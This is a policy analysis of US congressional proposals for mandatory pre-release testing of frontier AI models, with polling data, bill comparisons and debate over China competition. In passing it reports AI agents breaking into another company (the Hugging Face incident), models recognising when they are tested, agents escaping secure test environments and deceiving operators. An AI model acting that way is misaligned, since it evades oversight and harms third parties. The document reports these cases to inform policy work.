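| Rivalry with China | Raises C if delay could lose the American lead | Usually weaker |
| National security | Raises H, and raises q where officials have secret knowledge | Stronger |
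| Faulty product | Lowers p if the threat of lawsuits works; H is usually smaller | Weaker |
| Loss of control | Raises H enormously; p and q are in dispute | Depends on the tests |
| Harm to rights, children and jobs | Changes q, which is higher for a chatbot's behavior than for job losses | Mixed |

Competition with China is the main reason to think a day's delay could cost far more than $1 million. But a fixed 30-day review would postpone each release by about a month, and the delays need not add up from one model to the next. If Meserole's estimate of a four-to-six-month lead is right, a month's delay would use up between a sixth and a quarter of it. A review that often ran over its deadline would be much riskier. Chinese copying of American models, however, can be a reason for more scrutiny.

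Loss of control has the largest possible H, but it is not the best argument for review before release. If the harm is human extinction, even a tiny p seems to justify almost any delay. The same reasoning would justify a permanent ban, so the size of the harm can't explain why Congress should choose a 30-day review. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo both told senators that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which would lower q. Anyone who fully accepts Kokotajlo's view of testing has reason to prefer his limit on computing power, or Sanders's ban, to a brief check before release.

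Job losses are difficult to address through review before release, because a model that does an accountant's work well has no fault for a reviewer to fix. Encouraging a child to self-harm is a fault, and a reviewer could test a chatbot for it, although Congress would not need a national security agency to do the testing.

### What the test leaves out

Nobody can look up p in accident records. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit in the example is $30 million by the first estimate and $300,000 by the second. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows whether two people differ about the danger, the tests or the cost of waiting.

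It also undercounts the value of time. As with Mythos, a delay can give defenders a head start on repairs even if the reviewers find nothing new. A single number for q also leaves out how review might affect developers, who might test more carefully if they knew that outsiders would check their work, or less carefully if they thought the government would catch their mistakes.

The test adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, even though the developer earns the profit from an early release and strangers may suffer the harm. It also can't be used to determine whether some uses, such as face recognition by the police, are acceptable at all. And it includes only harm that a review before release could prevent, which excludes accidents during internal use.

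### Does the description change people's minds?

Experiments show that descriptions can change how people see AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, which predates ChatGPT, used a nationally representative online survey. Some respondents read a description of AI as social progress, and others read one of AI as a "Pandora's box". Those who read about progress were more supportive of AI. Adding pictures, including menacing movie robots, made no difference.

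*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants considered more likely than existential risks throughout. The article's main results do not show whether the headlines changed support for a particular law.

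Campaigners also want to know which message works best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four messages from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Some of the researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public on AI, but the more important limitation is that the method only ranks messages against one another. A parent may find a message about children most compelling and still support testing for biological weapons.

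The poor result for existential risk may also be out of date. In July and August 2026 the firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals responded to scripts as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible. The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the story may not account for the whole difference. Participants in the first round supported safeguards, including federal testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

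In a different kind of experiment, which varied the policy, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals on AI at work, in policing and in war. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, and left-right ideology made no difference. The researchers randomized the proposals, so they can attribute the 12-point difference to the emphasis on safety. They did not randomize beliefs about risk, so fear of AI may lead people to want more safety rules, or something else may cause both. None of the proposals mentioned testing before release.

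Lawmakers may respond differently from the public. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. They measured engagement by link clicks and webinar sign-ups, which take far less commitment than voting for a bill. Compared with plain background about the organization sending the emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Describing AI as an ethical issue worked as well as describing it as economic competition.

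None of these studies reports a comparison in which everyone received the same proposal and only the danger it was meant to address varied. Researchers would need that comparison to learn whether a description of the risk creates support for review.

### What polls show about testing before release

Polls strongly indicate that most Americans like the idea of testing. The most detailed questions are in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026.

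| Proposal in the question | All in favor | Against, or prefer the alternative | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Required review instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal review, compared to drug approval, instead of light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
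| A bill requiring companies to test before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |

Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when the question was about national security, and less supportive when it compared AI to drugs. These gaps may not come from how the risk was described, because the questions also proposed different policies. Chance may also explain part of the gaps, since each party had only about 350 respondents. The bill was the most popular item, perhaps because companies would do the testing. The national security question proposed testing by government experts and included a warning that officials might gain too much influence.

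AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says the results hold across different wordings. That is true of the majority in favor of some kind of oversight, but support for a particular policy depends heavily on the alternative. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose the same ban over mandatory safeguards.

The question on required review stated that companies "would be required to submit them for government safety review before releasing them", but did not specify what would happen if a model failed. Respondents who chose that option may have pictured compulsory early access, a power to block or full licensing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a separate question on blocking. In its July poll of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems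 before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one.

Polls disagree more about China. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September found that 81% put safety before innovation, while 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether safety or staying ahead of China matters more to people. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

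Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April that a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, which fits a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026) in which 54% of Republicans said American leadership in AI was important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

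Even when support is broad, voters may not punish a lawmaker who ignores it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in five countries in which AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. AI had become a prominent issue by the 2026 midterms, but much of the anger concerned data centers and jobs, and voting against a data center does not necessarily show support for testing models.

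### One description, several remedies

People who describe AI in the same way often want different policies, so the description alone doesn't determine the policy. Warnings about security preceded both the licensing body that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 and the voluntary order of June 2026. Two days after that order, Cable and Ramirez still disagreed about whether review should be mandatory.

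Competition with China has similarly been used to argue for different policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But in Congress, appeals to the race did not save the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and some Democrats have used the same rivalry to argue for clearer legal rules.

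The order of events does not show what caused what. A lawmaker may support testing because AI seems like a security threat, or may already want testing and call AI a security threat to win votes. Companies can also choose a description to win support for a policy they already want. The strongest sign that something other than wording matters is that the administration changed its policy on frontier models in 2026, after Mythos, although officials had talked about competition with China all along. Even then, the danger did not determine the remedy, since successive drafts of the order gave the government very different powers.

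## What kinds of review have been proposed in Congress?

Since September 2025, members of Congress have proposed mandatory federal testing, 45 days of early access for officials, licensed private auditors and a government power to block dangerous models. None of these proposals had become law by December 6, 2026. They differ most in whether a developer could still release a model after a reviewer finds something alarming. Some would allow it, while others would let an official or an auditor keep the model off the market.

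The tables below compare five proposals. Two of them were still outlines when they became public, so their details could change a great deal.

| Proposal | Models covered | What the developer provides, and when | Who tests | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Code, training data, parameters and other material on request, before release | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not cooperate |
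| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | A public report by the day of release; the largest companies also face regular audits | Licensed private auditors | Yes, the Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Senate Commerce draft (September 2026) | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Under negotiation | In dispute | Yes, though the developer could go to court |
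| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (September 2026) | Frontier models | A safety plan, and access at least 45 days before release | A new board in the Commerce Department | No veto reported |
| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | Those that could cause catastrophic harm | Proof from an independent audit, before release | Government and independent experts | Yes, release has to wait for the audit |

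| Proposal | Penalties | Effect on state law | Sponsors | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | None | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sent to Senate Commerce, September 29, 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day, or prison, for defying an emergency order | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Sent to House committees, July 23, 2026 |
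| Senate Commerce draft | Not public | Would override state AI laws | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Talks at a standstill, September 29, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Not reported | Not reported | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Blocked by Cruz, September 29, 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Undecided | Undecided | Cantwell (D) | No bill text as of October 7, 2026 |

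### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill two years after proposing a licensing body. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program to test advanced systems for dangerous behavior. Every developer above a computing-power threshold would have to take part before putting its model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it is better equipped than CAISI to run classified tests.

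Under the bill, a developer may deploy a model only if it is participating in the program and has handed over what the department asked for. The model doesn't have to reach any particular score, so a company that cooperated fully could still release it after receiving an alarming report. However, the department has no deadline for finishing its work and could delay a release by asking for more material. As written, the bill requires developers to give the department early access, but a cautious department could make it work much like licensing.

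The minimum fine of $1 million a day is small compared with a leading developer's revenue. Some developers might pay it to beat a rival to market, so the deterrent effect would depend largely on how far above the minimum the government was willing to go.

### Private auditors and an emergency brake

Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed of the five bills. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

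The duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the day of release, including the results of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it is following the plan, and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
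- A very large developer must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The thresholds here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

Under the revenue requirements, a well-funded company that spent billions on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would not count as large, so it would not need a safety plan or an audit. Such a company might be the most likely to keep its best model for internal use. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not adjust for more efficient algorithms in the way Altman suggested in 2023.

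The verification organizations would accept a developer's precautions if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An organization would report at least every six months, and sooner if it learned that an earlier finding no longer held. It would mostly judge the company's safety system as a whole, so a developer could release a new model between reports without outside approval. But the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time.

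The developer would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat that an auditor will lose its license if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous. But the bill also protects auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, so victims generally could not sue an auditor for carelessness.

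The government's strongest power is the emergency order, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, internal use or even development after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in federal court. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would include distilled copies made by anyone the order binds.

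The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026. Under the Act, it would have had to give written reasons and tell Congress within three days. Officials could still try to avoid these steps by giving a different reason for acting, and the flaw they described in June was fairly narrow.

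The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, which the bill lists as a critical safety incident. OpenAI's security staff made the connection on July 20, so a report would have been due within 72 hours, by July 23. It is harder to say whether the company should have reported the unauthorized message board that its staff noticed in May, because the 72 hours start only when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

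### Support and criticism of the FRONTIER Act

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, one of them, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. He pushed for a markup in September, where the committee would amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

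The main objection to the bill is that states could no longer impose their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits for them or report related incidents. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) presents this as preemption of state law only on the subjects the bill regulates. This preemption is much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025.

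Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that state laws would stop applying immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to set up. The bill's text largely supports him. Very large developers would not have to hire a verification organization until a year after the government licensed the first one, and safety plans would be due a year after the bill became law. The power to issue emergency orders has no such delay, so the country would have some protection in the meantime. Congress could fix most of the problem by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement began.

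ARI also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but an employee may know that a company is ignoring its safety plan before any incident happens.

### Warner's move from 21 days to 45

Warner proposed compulsory early access twice in 2026. The first proposal was part of "A Framework for America's AI Future", a package he released on July 21 that also covered data centers and the workforce. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the proposal would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release.

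According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA a model's parameters and technical details at least 21 days before release. The fine for failing to comply would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, a tenth of the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

The July bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities. It covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and models that someone could modify to do so. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss, but it is much harder to apply because a developer may not know what others could turn its model into.

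The September bill was simpler, and Warner told the Senate he had "pared down" his request as far as possible. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. The board would get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

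The change of agency matters as well as the longer period. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a new board would, but it might also hoard the flaws it finds, as Guariglia warned in June. A civilian board would have a smaller conflict of interest, though it would probably need the NSA's help with some testing.

### The Senate Commerce draft

In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating the bill most likely to pass the Senate, but its text had not been published. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged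 unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

This was a big change for Cruz, who in May 2025 had criticized both government approval before release and SB 1047, which had a similar duty of care. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, so Cruz may have been willing to accept only a narrow version.

Klobuchar and Cruz disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wanted "independent judges", possibly something like the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors, but he did not give details. The draft would also override state AI laws, something Cruz had wanted since 2025.

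Cruz canceled a markup he had planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that the negotiators were again divided over how far the bill should go. By September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to happen in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

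### September 29, 2026

That same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. Kennedy had tried the same procedure for his AI Emergency Button Act earlier that month and also failed, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Neither attempt shows how many senators would have supported either bill in an ordinary vote.

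Warner said that every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might fail on jobs, liability and national security too. Schatz asked whether companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves rather than maximize the value of their shares. Kim cited the safety incidents that companies had disclosed in recent weeks and said the bill could be part of a wider effort to maintain control.

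Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but gave several reasons for blocking the bill. He thought it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

The last objection was partly fair. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and it would have created a powerful new regulator without a committee vote. But Cruz chaired the committee that would normally have examined such a bill, and he had canceled its markup. The draft he was negotiating was also private. His concern about concentrated authority is stronger, because a board that writes the standards, tests the models and enforces the rules has few outside checks on its mistakes. The FRONTIER Act divides these jobs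 among private auditors, the Commerce Department and the courts, which makes it more complicated and slower to start.

Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The president and the executives then signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call quotes its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The document lists specific steps for companies and adds that it may eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations.

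Johnson praised the companies' promise of internal controls and of internal and external review. He said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to writing a bill. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

A better argument for the commitments is that companies can start following them immediately, whereas the FRONTIER Act's audits would take more than a year to begin. Congress could also see which precautions work before making them compulsory. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, similarly wanted to bring the industry together to find out what rules it could operate under, perhaps with a certification like those for quality management. But the commitments are unenforceable, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company after years of such promises.

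Hawley disagreed with his party's leaders. In a Washington Post op-ed published that day, he called for mandatory testing before deployment on national security grounds. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the midterms (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### What advocacy groups called the minimum

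Twenty organizations and five individuals had written to the Senate on September 16 about what any AI law should contain. The signatories of the letter, which ARI (2026) published, range from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the Institute for Family Studies, which is conservative. Kokotajlo signed too. They set three minimum conditions:

1. The government, not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
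2. Independent evaluation of advanced models should be mandatory.
3. Federal law should be a floor, leaving states free to add stricter rules.

Warner's bill meets the first condition. Its board would be independent of the companies, but the letter also asks for transparent evaluations. The FRONTIER Act does well on independent evaluation, at least for the largest developers, but it fails the third condition because it displaces some state rules, and the Senate Commerce draft would fail that condition more clearly.

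The groups also wanted more examination of models before developers deploy them internally, which goes beyond a check before public release. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would examine internal use, but the bill would not require developers to wait for the auditors before using a model internally.

### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell was not part of the Thune negotiations. On October 7 she published her own principles, which would bar the release of any covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met federal standards. NIST would write those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). They would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure test environments. Open-source models would get specialized standards.

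This is the closest of the five proposals to licensing. The developer would need a favorable result before every covered release, although the result would come from an auditor rather than a government office. If auditors were scarce or NIST was late with its standards, the release of safe models could be delayed. The framework sets no deadline for auditors or NIST.

In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide explained how the testing might be divided. Government specialists could test whether a model helps design biological or nuclear weapons, since that testing may require classified knowledge. Outside groups, which already have the expertise, could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The division is sensible, and it might also help resolve the disagreement between Klobuchar and Cruz over whether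 government or independent experts should do the work.

Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, the Indiana Republican, to establish NIST's AI center in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Her October framework would use the same agency but make the standards mandatory. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal and that the framework might become several bipartisan bills.

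### Bills that rely on lawsuits

The liability bill that Hawley planned with Murphy would complement his testing bill, not replace it. On the day Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

Neither plan would require anyone to examine a model before release, but they could pass alongside a review law. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, preserves general state laws that do not target AI developers, so people could probably still bring ordinary negligence claims.

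### A model that is ready on March 1, 2027

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model on March 1, 2027, and gives it to reviewers that day. Suppose also that Congress had passed each bill early enough for its system to be running. (This is hypothetical. The Energy Department's 90 days alone would have required a law by December 1, 2026.)

| Rule | Earliest release | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
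| June 2026 order, if the developer declines to take part | March 1 | Only the developer |
| June 2026 order, with the full 30 days of access | March 31 for trusted partners, and possibly later for the public | Only the developer |
| Warner's 45-day rule | April 15 | No reported veto, though the board could enforce its standards |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | March 1 if the department needs nothing more; otherwise no fixed date | The Energy Department, if the developer does not cooperate |
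| FRONTIER Act | March 1, with a public report | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |

The 45-day rule imposes the longest guaranteed delay, but it seems to give officials less power over the final decision than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or the FRONTIER Act. A developer could avoid most of the delay by submitting a nearly finished version early. If the board accepted a version delivered on January 15, the company could still release the model on March 1. But further training after submission could change the model, so that officials would have tested something different from what the public gets.

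The FRONTIER Act would usually cause no delay, but in an emergency it could delay a model much longer than the other bill would. If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, it could last until April 15. A final order issued that day would run until July 14, and the Secretary could then renew it. The choice between the two bills is partly between a short wait for every model and a long wait for the few that alarm officials. The emergency power works only if somebody has already noticed the danger, and the 45-day wait for every model is meant to provide time to notice it.

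### The next Congress

Any of these bills not enacted by January 3, 2027, will expire when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Roll Call noted in October that Cantwell could return as chair of Senate Commerce if her party won, which would let her schedule a markup of her own proposal. Cruz would lose control of the committee's agenda, but he could still object to unanimous consent.

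Democrats have said clearly that they want to act on AI. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), a December 4 Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, describes their argument that AI's rapid growth demands a response. Jeffries has promised an investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. It is less clear which form of review the party prefers. Warner wants early access, Cantwell wants an audit before release, and Trahan has sponsored a bill that would let most models be released without either. Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence.

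Senators also have to decide which committee will write the law. In his November letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, Hickenlooper asked for a select committee on AI. The work is scattered among committees. For example, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to Senate Commerce even though the Energy Department would do the testing. A single committee could hire technical staff and consider testing, security and liability together.

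But the new committee could only investigate and recommend unless the Senate gave it the power to send bills to the floor. With that power, it would take work away from existing committees, whose chairs would have good reason to resist. Cantwell in particular would have a lot to lose, since her framework depends on NIST, which Senate Commerce oversees. Setting up and staffing a new committee could also use up some of the months in which Democrats hoped to pass a law.

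A bill from any committee will normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override a veto. Democrats will therefore need Republican support. The FRONTIER Act already has some in the House, and in the Senate, Hawley supports mandatory testing. Winning more Republican votes may require preempting state laws. Cruz has demanded preemption, and the advocacy groups have asked Congress to refuse it.

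## How strong are the objections to mandatory review?

Any review law will need Republican votes, and its opponents worry about more than state laws. They argue that mandatory review would let China catch up, duplicate existing law, protect the largest companies, give power to officials who may be unqualified or vindictive, and restrict speech. Each argument has some merit, but most are much stronger against licensing or an open-ended wait than against 30 or 45 days of early access.

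### Would delay let China catch up?

AI now does much of the work of building better AI, so a small lead could grow into a large one. A rule that binds only American companies would give China time to catch up, and China may not slow down in return. A country that falls behind might never recover. Cruz and several company heads made this argument prominent in 2025. Its strength depends partly on how far behind Chinese models are now.

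In April, CAISI (2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models in five fields, including hacking and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The choice of tests seems to explain most of the difference between the two estimates. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a published set of hard science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test is probably the better guide, because developers can't easily train a model on questions they haven't seen.

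Most other estimates of the gap are between three and nine months. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, told the House select committee on China that it was about seven months (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). DeepSeek conceded three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months (Ahmed, 2026). But Stanford's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap has effectively closed, according to State of AI.

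The gap also depends on the task. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 achieved none. But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gave it a way in.

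Chinese developers owe part of their position to American models. Mahmood cited a report from Anthropic that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with its models. He argued that distillation would naturally keep China a steady few months behind, while independent research would be very unlikely to. But the gap could also stay steady if both countries added chips and ideas at similar rates. Mahmood accepted that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire explains that distillation replaces only part of the training process. The rest takes a lot of computing power, much of it from American chips.

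If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, a delay does less harm than it seems to. A Chinese company can't distill a model until it has access to it, so delaying an American release by a month also delays the copy. During a review before public release, the developer could still use the model to build the next one, which is how a small lead would grow. The main losses would be sales and the foreign customers who Smith said might be hard to win back.

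In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, tries to answer that for slowing frontier research itself, a much more drastic policy than review. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power for AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, it could give up some speed and still keep pace. He describes the analysis as preliminary, and it depends heavily on export controls. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

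Parrack also points out that moving fast causes delays of its own. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. A 30-day review that prevented one such failure might add no delay overall.

China already has a form of review before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions that the standard treats as off limits, and no more than 5% of the ordinary ones. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company had needed months to pass.

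Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier despite a process that can take longer than Warner's 45 days. But the Chinese rules are mainly about controlling political and other objectionable content, and they exempt research and services that are not open to the public in China. They are not evidence that Beijing would hold back a model because it was good at hacking.

Competition with China is a good argument against a license with no deadline or controls that slow research inside a company, but a poor one against publishing safety plans or a short, fixed period of early access. The best test would be whether Chinese models fall much further behind as American companies stop others from distilling their models. If the gap does grow that much, copying was important, and delaying a release gives up little of the lead. Researchers would have to separate that effect from the effect of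 tighter chip controls, which are also supposed to widen the gap.

### Is existing law enough?

On December 2, 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees held a hearing on cyberattacks involving AI (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said the country already had laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers. He wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones" (quoted in White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). He also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then.

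Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the fullest case for relying on existing law. He said the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). People designed the test environments, issued the passwords and other credentials, set the agents' objectives and supervised them, and the law can require those people to take reasonable care. He wanted the FTC to investigate AI developers' security under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

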